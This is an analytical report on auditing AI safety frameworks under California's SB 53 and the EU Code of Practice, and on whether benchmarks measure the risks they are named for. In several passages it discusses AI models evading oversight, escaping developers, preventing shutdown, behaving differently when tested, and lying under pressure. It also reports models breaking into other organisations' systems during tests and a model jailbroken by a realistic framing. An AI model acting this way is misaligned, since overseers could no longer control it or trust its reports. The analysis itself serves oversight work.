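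10. assessing and managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

Several of these presuppose an assessment, particularly the second and the tenth. But the law requires the company to describe its approach to the subject, without setting a method or a standard. If Halden, the invented developer, wrote that its engineers decide by discussion whether a model has reached a cyber threshold, it would have described an approach without promising any tests. It is uncertain whether a court would accept such a thin description.

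The reporting rules have the same limit. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. If the framework doesn't require an assessment of a particular risk, the developer may have nothing to summarise for that risk.

The table below compares the two texts by risk.

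| Risk | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Evaluation required | In the definition; developer chooses how to assess it |
| Cyberattack by an unsupervised model | Evaluation required | In the definition; developer chooses how to assess it |
| Cyberattack by a person using a model | Evaluation required | Apparently outside the definition |
| Loss of control | Evaluation required | In the definition if the model evades control; developer chooses how to assess it |
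| Harmful manipulation | Evaluation required | Not in the definition |
| Other risks | Evaluation required if the company identifies the risk as systemic | Covers only serious crimes such as murder or theft by an unsupervised model |

An auditor who finds no evaluation requirement in a Californian framework should also check for redactions. Companies may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must generally describe what kind of material they removed and why, so the auditor can tell a missing requirement from one that may have been redacted.

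### Company policies beside the laws

Brundage and colleagues compare company policies with these two texts and with New York's RAISE Act, which they put in the same column as SB 53. They write about third-party audits with access to companies' confidential information and propose four categories of risk that these audits should cover.

| Category | Company policies | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU Code |
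|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Unintended system behaviour | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Information security | Full | Full | Full |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partial | Not included | Partial |

Every category appears in at least two columns. The only complete gap is that the two American laws don't cover emergent social phenomena. These are harms that arise from interaction between people and AI but aren't clearly misuse or malfunction, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm.

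The categories are too broad to show most differences. Misuse includes both biological weapons and fraud, so a "partial" entry doesn't show which of them a policy leaves out. One column also pools at least seven companies, which hides the differences between them. With narrower categories, some risks would probably appear in only one column. Environmental damage and the welfare of animals and other non-humans are among the Code's examples, but neither is in SB 53's definition or among the main risks in the recent OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks.

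The table is also a scope comparison, so a "full" rating doesn't mean anyone has to test for the category. For example, SB 53 and the Code both get "full" for information security, but the duties there are mostly to protect systems rather than evaluate models.

### Whether fines encourage weaker promises

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer can incur it by failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework.

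Penalizing a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose the law covers Halden, which has promised to test before every release whether its model can break into defended networks. Halden risks a penalty if it skips that test, but not if it skips assessing how persuasive a model is, because it said only that it "may" do so. A cautious lawyer might advise Halden to promise cyber-offence tests only "where appropriate", which would leave one firm requirement instead of two. The lawyer might also suggest deleting manipulation from the list of risks, which would improve Halden's coverage ratio.

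The main counterargument is that the law sets a minimum. SB 53 defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a document that left out the risk of models evading control would probably not qualify. Failing to publish a compliant framework carries the same maximum penalty as breaking one, so Halden couldn't escape liability by deleting loss of control from its framework.

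This only partly solves the problem, because Halden could still delete manipulation, which isn't in the law's definition. The minimum also covers which subjects a framework must address, not how firmly the company must commit, so it does little to stop Halden from adding "where appropriate" to every sentence. The Code protects better against both changes because its list of risks and its duty to evaluate don't depend on the company's wording.

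Two other rules in SB 53 may discourage evasion. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't weaken a promise quietly. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A company that prominently listed a risk and then did nothing about it might violate that rule.

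A one-million-dollar fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of even the smallest company that could face it for breaking its framework. A fine that small is unlikely to determine what a company writes, though several violations, a public lawsuit and bad publicity would cost more.

### Frameworks since the law took effect

OpenAI's documents offer mixed evidence for the incentive argument. The company added harmful manipulation to its named risks in May 2026, after SB 53 took effect, so liability did not stop it from naming more. It probably added the risk because the Code requires signatories to address manipulation. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation only "exploratory", which fits the incentive argument better.

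Anthropic's case is also ambiguous. If Nathan Calvin is right that its Frontier Compliance Framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy, that fits the argument, under which a company would put its more ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. But Anthropic has also weakened the Responsible Scaling Policy, and SB 53 doesn't explain that well if California enforces the compliance framework rather than the policy.

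In 2025, before there was any liability, Stelling and colleagues found that loose wording was common. Brundage and colleagues, describing practice up to December of that year, also found many companies' claims too vague to verify. Two companies' documents aren't enough to show whether SB 53 changed the wording. A fair test would compare the risks named and the share of promises that are firm before and after January 2026, both for companies that SB 53 covers and for similar companies that it doesn't.

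### Enforcement by late 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By then it was in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public.

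The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday.

One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq, though Arab48 connects the figure of 30 to safety measures. The Commission did not initially name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*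 (2026) relayed a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests because the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied to the incidents.

The Commission can request information without finding that a company broke the law. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, and so may run a required test that the developer left out. As far as the public record shows, the Commission had announced no fine against a model provider by early December. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that enforcement would need far more staff and recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people.

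Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The watchdog group that accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore publicise its complaint but not seek a fine. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, but no court has ruled on the case yet. There is no public record of a developer paying a penalty for breaking its own framework.

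## Whether the evaluations used test the named risks

A developer can run every evaluation that its framework or the law requires and still learn little about a risk, because a test named for a risk may not measure it. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models on chemical weapons in two ways and got different results.

WMDP-Chem is a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of them correctly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. A second test used the same questions, rewritten as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of these requests, and the other three models with fewer than 15%.

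A framework that promises only "an evaluation for chemical weapons" could be satisfied by testing either a model's knowledge or its refusals. OpenAI's o1 was as dangerous as GPT-4o when judged by its knowledge, but about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro when judged by its refusals. Bowen and colleagues argue that developers need both tests, since a refusal test measures only a safeguard. These models are old, but the question of which test was used arises with any newer report.

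### From a risk to a test question

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its users want to measure. The "construct" is something nobody can observe directly, such as a student's grasp of chemistry or a model's ability to help a terrorist. Consistent scores don't make a test valid, since a spelling test can give the same result every time without measuring a student's grasp of chemistry.

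To build a safety evaluation, the developer starts with a risk, imagines a scenario in which the harm occurs, works out which capabilities or tendencies the model would need, and writes test items for them. At any step, the developer can make a choice that leaves the test measuring something other than the risk, as these examples for cyber offence show.

| Step | Question for the auditor | Example of a break |
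|---|---|---|
| Risk to threat scenario | Does the scenario represent the harm the framework names? | The risk is an attack on a power grid, but the scenario is theft from a small online shop |
| Scenario to capability | Is this ability enough to carry out the scenario? | The developer tests whether the model can find software flaws, but the attack also requires moving through a network undetected |
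| Capability to test item | Does success on the item require the ability? | The item is a multiple-choice question about hacking tools, which a model can answer from memory |
| Test item to score | Does the score reflect how the model would perform in real use? | The model recognises the test and behaves differently, or the testers give it poor tools |

Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) describes a consensus among developers, outside evaluators and government agencies that existing tests could only spot-check a risk, because they covered few of the possible threat scenarios. Evaluators also had no principled way to measure how hard they had tried to draw out an ability, so a low score couldn't rule the ability out.

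No test supports perfect reasoning from its results to the named risk, so recording where that reasoning fails is more useful than rejecting the test. An auditor can also record what the test does measure, which might be knowledge, performance on a realistic task, a tendency, or a safeguard.

An incomplete test can still be informative. If a model can't find simple flaws in software even with good tools and a fair try, it almost certainly can't run a whole cyberattack by itself, so a bad score on an easy test is decent evidence of safety. A good score removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the model could carry out the attack.

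### xAI's honesty test for loss of control

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used a test of honesty to judge the risk of loss of control. In the December 2025 version of its safety framework, xAI (2025) set one numerical criterion for this risk: a model's dishonesty rate had to be below one in two on a benchmark called MASK. The test asks a model a question neutrally, asks again while pressing it to lie, and compares the answers.

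The link between the risk and this test is weak. xAI mentions scenarios in which an AI system escapes its developers, copies itself across servers or prevents its own shutdown. These would take considerable hacking skill, which MASK doesn't measure. They might also involve deceiving people, but MASK measures whether a model lies when someone pressures it to. A model that obeyed every instruction, including an instruction to lie, would do badly on MASK even though its operators fully controlled it, while a model planning to escape could pass by telling the truth about ordinary facts. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by the writer of AI Lab Watch, says MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment".

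The honesty that MASK tests is relevant to control, because people who supervise a model rely partly on what it tells them. xAI also points out that realistic tests are hard to build, because a model may recognise one and change its behaviour. But these are reasons to use MASK alongside other tests, and MASK was the only test with a threshold. The threshold was also very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed.

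xAI didn't keep to it. The criterion dates from August 2025, and a week after publishing it the company announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. According to the LessWrong version of the same post, xAI argued that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. This is a strange defence for the risk in question. A coding agent works directly on computers, which is where an AI system would most likely slip out of its operators' control.

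In its current framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) no longer mentions MASK or gives any numerical threshold. Its tests for loss of control now include "behavioral evaluations, simulated deployments in controlled sandboxes, and post-deployment monitoring". A simulated deployment can test the risk much more directly than a factual question, because the model has something to escape from. But xAI doesn't name any of these tests. It also says it reviews "risk tiers" before accepting a risk, but doesn't say what they are.

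xAI has replaced a weak test, which outsiders could criticise, with tests that may be better but that nobody outside the company can identify. A coverage audit would count loss of control as a risk with a required evaluation under both versions of the framework. For validity, the auditor should record a weak test under the old version and "unknown" under the new one.

### Mapping public benchmarks to the EU Code

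xAI chose a public benchmark, and many developers report results on such tests. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, measured how far six of them address the risks in the EU Code of Practice.

They first listed 23 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used, according to the companies' public documents. They kept five that seemed able to test what the Code asks about, and added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the documents mentioned, to see whether a newer benchmark would do better. Together, the six benchmarks gave them 194,955 questions.

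| Benchmark | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | Exam questions in 57 subjects |
| BBQ | 58,492 | Social bias |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | Everyday reasoning |
| Big-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 23 kinds of task that earlier models found difficult |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Very hard questions written by experts |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | Questions that invite false answers |

The other side of the comparison consists of 13 capabilities and nine tendencies that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. The capabilities include offensive hacking and evading human oversight, and the tendencies include hallucination, bias and power-seeking.

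Prandi and colleagues used a language model to label almost 200,000 questions, which were too many to label by hand. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with every capability or tendency each one tested. Three models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts, with agreement that Prandi and colleagues rate as substantial or better. They then used it to label the whole corpus, allowing several labels per question.

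More than half of the questions were labeled as tests of hallucination. Another 56,249 tested bias, nearly all of them from BBQ, and 36,258 tested whether a model performs reliably. Only 31 questions concerned offensive hacking, 17 concerned CBRN threats, and five concerned autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research, and none concerned collusion or conflict between AI systems.

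Prandi and colleagues also averaged the shares across the six benchmarks, so that a large benchmark wouldn't dominate. On average, hallucination accounts for 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions and unreliable performance for 31.2%.

### The 88% figure for manipulation

The Code doesn't assign capabilities and tendencies to its four specified risks, so Prandi and colleagues did this by judgement and added up the questions for each risk. The last column below counts only the questions on the capability most central to each risk.

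| Specified risk | Questions counted | Share of corpus | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving (0.33%) |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN threats (0.01%) |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive hacking (0.02%) |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

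Prandi and colleagues conclude from the 88.2% figure that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. That may be true, but neither is the same as manipulation. The Code's risk is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, whereas a hallucination is a mistake, and a model that was always wrong would be bad at manipulating people. Of the 171,846 questions counted toward this risk, 104,640 were included because they test for hallucination and 56,249 because they test for bias.

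Even the 642 questions are doubtful evidence, because all six benchmarks compare a model's answer with a fixed correct one, so they don't measure whether the model changes anybody's mind. The questions include 300 puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard and 245 exam questions from MMLU.

The totals also count some questions more than once. Prandi and colleagues assign 59,818 manipulation labels in BBQ, although the benchmark has only 58,492 questions. Several counts also differ slightly between their tables, with hallucination at 104,640 in one and 106,680 in another. These differences are too small to matter here.

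The counts for the other risks also look too high. In the loss-of-control row, 813 of the 844 questions (96%) are counted because they are labelled as misalignment with human values. Prandi and colleagues examined these and found that most were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. Answers to such questions give very little evidence about whether a model will accept being shut down.

More than half of the questions in the CBRN row count because Gemini labeled them as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. Almost all of these come from Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini gave that label to 1,852 of the 2,500 questions and the hallucination label to exactly 1,852 as well. Gemini probably attached both labels to the same questions by mistake. The exam consists of hard academic questions, which makes this much more likely than Prandi and colleagues' inference that harmful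 use is a high priority in the exam.

Checking Gemini against the experts could easily have missed errors in the rarest categories. If 17 of the 194,955 questions concern CBRN threats, a sample of 597 would contain 0.05 of them on average, too few to show how well Gemini recognises them. MMLU has whole subjects on virology and computer security, so a more generous coder might have found more than 16 questions on CBRN threats and 29 on hacking in MMLU. But Gemini would have to have missed a huge number of questions for these benchmarks to be serious tests of either risk.

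### Practice questions in the corpus

Prandi and colleagues don't say which parts of MMLU they used, but their total of 115,700 exactly matches the standard public release, which contains 14,042 test questions, 1,531 validation questions, 285 worked examples and 99,842 auxiliary training questions. Their corpus therefore almost certainly includes the training set.

Training questions make up 86% of the MMLU questions and 51% of the whole corpus. They come from other multiple-choice tests, and developers don't report scores on them. Gemini applied the hallucination label to 88,648 MMLU questions, and at least 72,790 of those must be training questions, because MMLU has only 15,858 others.

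The study's percentages of the corpus should therefore be quoted with caution. Its averages across benchmarks are safer, because MMLU counts for only one-sixth of them. Its zeros are the safest, because removing the training set would leave 95,113 questions without adding any about self-replication.

### Tests outside the six benchmarks

The main finding is that reporting scores on these six benchmarks doesn't show that a developer has assessed the Code's four risks. This is correct and useful but not very surprising, since MMLU, for example, wasn't designed to detect a model that evades its supervisors.

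The stronger claim, that the field had no established way to detect such capabilities, depends largely on the choice of benchmarks. The list of 23 included biology tests from SecureBio, which both OpenAI and Anthropic used, but Prandi and colleagues left these out of the corpus without explaining why. They also excluded coding benchmarks because they judged them to have little direct relevance to safety, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both used one of them, SWE-bench, as evidence about automated AI research.

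More specialised tests were already public. The Future of Life Institute recorded in a 2025 comparison of model reports that Google DeepMind had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with five evaluations of its ability to get around oversight and seven of its awareness of its own situation, and had released these evaluations as open source. For AI research, Google used the open benchmark RE-Bench, and OpenAI used five tests, including PaperBench. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) also covers uncontrolled AI research and strategic deception.

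Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies run specialised and often confidential evaluations, but reply that this supports their point because these evaluations aren't part of a standardised system of public accountability. The reply works for confidential tests but is weaker for results that a company published in a system card from a test others could run.

Instead of sorting old questions, evaluators can start with the risks and write new questions for them. AIR-Bench, from 2024, did this with a list of risks drawn from government regulations and company policies. Prandi and colleagues mention it as an attempt to test models against the concerns of different jurisdictions, and note that models' results varied widely. Writing a prompt for every risk on the list ensures that none is left out. But AIR-Bench mainly tests whether a model refuses a harmful request, so for a risk like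 cyber offence it measures a safeguard and provides little evidence about the underlying capability.

### The Systemic Risk Index

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) organise benchmarks under the Code's four risks and run them on current models. Their Systemic Risk Index, from September 2026, grades 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks.

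Legal categories are broad and most benchmarks measure something specific, so the mapping links each benchmark to a harm, using the MIT AI Risk Repository, and then each harm to one of the four risks. This intermediate step is an improvement on adding up labels. A critic can accept, for example, that a benchmark measures willingness to write propaganda and still deny that this is harmful manipulation in the Code's sense.

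Each item goes through three stages. The model first answers the published version, but this answer doesn't count towards the grade because the model may have seen the item in training. It then answers four variations: a paraphrase, a change between formal and casual language, a different framing of the request, and a follow-up asking it to reconsider. Finally, another model places the request inside a realistic job, with a long system prompt and invented documents.

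The last stage can reverse a result. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused a plain request to build an AI that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. When the same request came from a "lead strategist" at a consulting firm, with a meeting transcript attached, the model began outlining the system. An evaluator who used only the published item would have recorded a pass.

The dashboard can show each model's average score or its worst-case score, which counts only the lowest result for each item. Worst-case scores are 14 to 37 points lower than average scores. For instance, Claude Sonnet 5 falls from 88 to 73, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B falls from 72 to 36.

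A rewritten item may also no longer test the intended risk. Emmerson and colleagues had a human judge compare 96 rewritten items with the originals, and the judge found that 83% still tested the same harm. Only 67% of the manipulation items did, and half of the paraphrased manipulation items did. These figures are rough because each combination of risk and rewriting method had only eight pairs, but they suggest that manipulation items are unusually sensitive to wording.

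The evidence is very uneven across the four risks:

| Risk | Tests that count towards the grade | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 2 | Whether the model helps with dangerous requests |
| Cyber offence | 3 | Whether the model agrees to help with attacks, or gives useful help |
| Loss of control | 1 | Whether the model says it wants power, resources or survival |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | A mixture of propaganda requests, political attitudes, flattery and other behaviour |

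A model's grade for loss of control thus depends on a single set of forced-choice questions about its goals. This test shares a weakness with xAI's honesty test, since a model with bad intentions could give reassuring answers. It also doesn't measure ability, even though a model that claims to want power but can't use a computer is less of a threat than one that can use a computer but denies wanting power.

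Manipulation has 11 tests, but that doesn't ensure they measure a model's ability to manipulate people. One compares how warmly a model rates democratic and autocratic leaders, and another has it agree or disagree with statements from a mid-century questionnaire on authoritarian personality. Neither measures persuasion, since a model could express alarming political views without being able to persuade anyone. PersuSafety comes closer because the model is asked to persuade someone for an unethical purpose, but the score reflects whether the model agrees to try, not how well it would persuade.

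The CBRN grades show the same split that Bowen and colleagues found. In the worst-case view, OpenAI's models get 82.4 out of 100, an A-minus, but they get 4.9, an F-minus, on a sample of questions from WMDP, the benchmark that includes WMDP-Chem. The WMDP scoring is reversed, so a low score means extensive knowledge about making weapons. Emmerson and colleagues report this result as a "diagnostic" but leave it out of the grade because they think it doesn't reflect the risk. Leaving it out is defensible if the aim is to measure how a model behaves today, but the WMDP result may matter more than the A-minus to someone worried about a stolen or jailbroken model.

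Readers can vary how much capability counts. If *s* is a model's safety score, *c* its general capability on an outside index and *w* the weight a reader chooses between 0 and 1, the dashboard calculates

Score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The weight *w* sets how much a model's score depends on capability rather than behaviour, from 0 (behaviour only) to 1 (capability only). Higher capability, *c*, makes the score worse. But *c* measures general ability, so a model that excels at office work gets a worse CBRN score even if it knows no virology.

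Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say the index is neither a complete measure of systemic risk nor a test of legal compliance. Users may not understand this. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. Still, the index has a big advantage over a framework that mentions only "a set of benchmarks", because Emmerson and colleagues list each test and describe what counts as a failure. None of the objections above would have been possible without those details.

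### What developers reported in 2025

An auditor who knows which tests are relevant can look for their results in the developer's system cards. For each named risk, the result is *published* if the developer reports an outcome in the card with enough detail to interpret it, *asserted* if the developer says only that it tested for the risk, and *absent* if the developer says nothing about testing for it.

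Sorting the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison in this way gives a stark picture:

| Company and model | Biological and chemical | Cyber offence | AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Published | Published | Published | Published |
| OpenAI, o3 | Published | Published | Published | Published (outside tests only) |
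| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | Asserted | Asserted | Absent | Absent |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Three companies account for all 12 published results, and 14 of the 28 entries are marked absent. Meta's entries show why assertions need their own label. Meta said that experts had designed tests for weapons and that it had evaluated whether the model could automate cyberattacks, but it gave no numbers and few details.

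The institute chose the columns, and they don't match each company's list of risks. For example, there is no column for manipulation. A "published" result may also come from a weak test. Apollo Research notes that a significant number of the original SWE-bench problems were impossible or too vague to solve, which made reported scores misleading.

xAI was criticised for more than Grok 3. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported on 17 July that the company had released its next model with no system card at all, although it claimed to have tested the model internally. A card did follow. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, and it was the company's first.

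### xAI's framework and its cards in 2026

xAI now publishes cards with its models, and the gap is in their contents. The framework of June 2026 names four risks: CBRN, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to the framework, xAI conducts "state-of-the-art model evaluations" for each identified risk, and these are a precondition for public release.

The next table compares those four risks with two cards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) dates from April, before the new framework, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from August, after it. (SpaceXAI is another name for xAI.)

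| Risk named in the June 2026 framework | Grok 4.20, April | Grok 4.6, August |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Published | Published: seven biology and chemistry tests, and a test of refusals for CBRN weapons |
| Offensive cybersecurity | Published | Published: four tests |
| Loss of control | Published, in a section of its own | Partial: tests of honesty and sycophancy under "Behaviors" |
| Harmful manipulation | Published, in a section of its own | Absent |

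In April, xAI's framework had only two main categories, malicious use and loss of control, but the company also reported on manipulation. By August it had added manipulation to its named risks but no longer reported on it in the card. The card probably does not cover manipulation under another label, because SpaceXAI says that each evaluation has its own subsection, and none of them concerns manipulation.

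For loss of control, the card reports an honesty test that uses a revised version of MASK, a benchmark the framework no longer includes. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* does the same. The simulated deployments that the framework describes would have been more relevant evidence, but neither card's list of contents mentions them.

Some results in the Grok 4.6 card may be relevant to loss of control without appearing under a safety heading. SpaceXAI reports three tests of "R&D enablement" and presents AI research as a skill the model is getting better at. OpenAI tracks similar abilities as a risk. An auditor should therefore read the whole card, including the parts that advertise the model.

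The seven capability tests in the CBRN row cover only biology and chemistry, while nuclear and radiological weapons appear only under refusals. Outside evidence on refusals is mixed. In a biosecurity evaluation by the company LatchBio, Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the harmful tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones. xAI points out that no other model tested scored above 50% on both, but Grok 4.6 still failed to refuse about two in five harmful tasks. xAI's previous framework required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test. The two tests aren't comparable, so the LatchBio result doesn't show that Grok 4.6 would have missed the old limit, but the new framework gives no limit to compare the model with.

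The missing manipulation result doesn't prove that xAI broke its framework. The company may have run a test and left it out of the card, since it promises to document its results but not to publish them all. It might also argue that no new test was due. Under the framework, xAI must do a full assessment at least once a year and "may" run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model. Grok 4.6 could count as an update because it is a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5, according to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the statement that evaluations are a precondition for release. To settle this, an auditor would need to ask xAI when it last tested a model for manipulation and what test it used.

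## Agreement between human coders and language models

Each label in a coverage audit, such as "required" or "absent", depends on how someone read a passage, and readers differ even on well-known documents. Stelling and colleagues described OpenAI's autonomy risks as tracked, while Coggins and colleagues coded them as subjects for research. Auditors can measure how often readers disagree by having two people code the same text and comparing their labels. They can test a language model the same way to see whether it can take over some of the reading, which matters when auditing many frameworks on a small budget.

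### Coding the same text twice

In independent double coding, two people apply the same codebook (the written rules for assigning passages to categories) to the same documents without seeing each other's labels. For each named risk, each coder labels evaluation "required" or "not required" and copies the sentence they based the label on. If the second coder could see the first coder's answers, some of their agreement would come from the second deferring to the first.

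The coders first code a few documents as a pilot. They compare labels, find the rules they understood differently, and rewrite those rules. They repeat this with new documents until the rules stop changing. Agreement figures should come only from documents coded after the last change, because the coders have already discussed the answers for the earlier ones.

Coders should save their original labels before discussing them. Otherwise, nobody can later calculate how often they disagreed or tell whether one coder kept giving way to the other.

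Recorded disagreements can also reveal a missing coding rule, as they did in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.6 drafted labels for 75 items, each concerning a rule from the EU AI Act, EU data protection law or US securities regulation. To check them, three of the paper's co-authors labelled each item yes, no or not applicable, without seeing the model's labels or each other's. Their most common answer differed from the model's on 18 items. In 12 of these, a person judged that the rule didn't apply, while the model had labelled it as applicable but not met by the text.

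Coders in a coverage audit could easily disagree in the same way, with one treating a risk as outside the framework's scope and the other treating it as named but untested. If they settled each case as it came up, they might never notice that the codebook lacks a rule for telling these categories apart.

In a second round, the three annotators relabelled 35 contested items after receiving the conditions under which each rule applies, which the model had been given from the start. All three still disagreed with the model on five of the 75 items. The conditions probably cleared up some real confusion, but some extra agreement was to be expected because the annotators were now following the same instructions as the model.

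Double coding a whole document is realistic if it isn't too long. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four people each classified all 87 requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items that both coders label the same way. This can be high even if one of them barely reads the text. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

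κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each coder assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two coders check a framework against a list of 24 risks:

| | Second coder: required | Second coder: not required |
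|---|---|---|
| First coder: required | 4 | 3 |
| First coder: not required | 3 | 14 |

The two coders agree on 18 of 24 risks, so *p*ₒ is 0.75. Each coder labels seven risks "required" and 17 "not required". By chance, both would label a risk "required" with probability 7/24 × 7/24, or 0.085, and "not required" with probability 17/24 × 17/24, or 0.502. These sum to a *p*ₑ of 0.587. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.587) ÷ (1 − 0.587), or about 0.39.

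Agreement of 75% is unimpressive because a second coder who marked every risk "not required" without doing the reading would still have agreed with the first on 17 risks, or 71%. Kappa would have been 0 in that case.

A kappa of 0.39 is too low to support a finding that depends on these labels. The framework could require tests for anywhere from four to ten of the 24 risks, depending on how the coders resolve their six disagreements.

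### When one label is rare

Kappa becomes unstable when nearly every item gets the same label, as is common in this kind of audit. Coggins and colleagues, for example, found some requested evaluation in only three of 24 subdomains. Suppose two coders agree on "required" for one risk and "not required" for 21, and disagree on the other two, with each coder labeling one of them "required". The table shows how kappa changes if the second coder switches one label.

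| Second coder's change | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.45 |
| Changes the one shared "required" to "not required" | 88% | −0.06 |
| Accepts the first coder's other "required" | 96% | 0.78 |

Changing one label out of 24 can lower kappa from 0.45 to below zero, which is worse than chance, or raise it to a level most researchers would accept. In the earlier example, comparable changes would move kappa only to 0.26 or 0.52. With rare labels, chance agreement is 85%, so kappa depends on the remaining 15 percentage points, and each risk accounts for four of them.

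An auditor should therefore publish the four counts beside kappa, along with the agreement on each label. Positive agreement is twice the number of items that both coders labelled "required", divided by the total number of "required" labels they gave. It is 57% in the first example and 50% in the second (before any change). Negative agreement, the same calculation for "not required", is 82% in the first and 95% in the second. The second pair of coders therefore agree well on "not required" but poorly on "required".

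Another option is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is more stable when one label is rare. It gives 0.57 for the first example and 0.90 for the second. But 0.90 is a misleadingly high score for two coders who agreed on only one of the three risks that either marked "required", so AC1 shouldn't replace the counts.

*LITMUS* (2026), a project that links uses of AI to possible risks, reports agreement (AC1) among three human raters, and again with GPT-4o added. The two scores were close, which the paper takes as support for including the model. However, with four raters, three of the six pairs are still pairs of humans, so a combined score can hide poor agreement between the model and the humans. It is safer to report agreement among the humans separately from the model's agreement with each of them.

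### MIT's map of governance documents

Double-coding a thousand documents is too much work for two people, so researchers at MIT and CSET tried using a language model. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, standards and similar texts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since extended the mapping to more than 1,000 documents, using a March 2026 version of the archive.

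Six documents are enough to expose a bad model, but too few to test how well a good one recognises rare risks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used the project's labels for 684 federal documents. Only nine mentioned multi-agent risks and none mentioned AI welfare, so six typical documents would probably contain no example of either.

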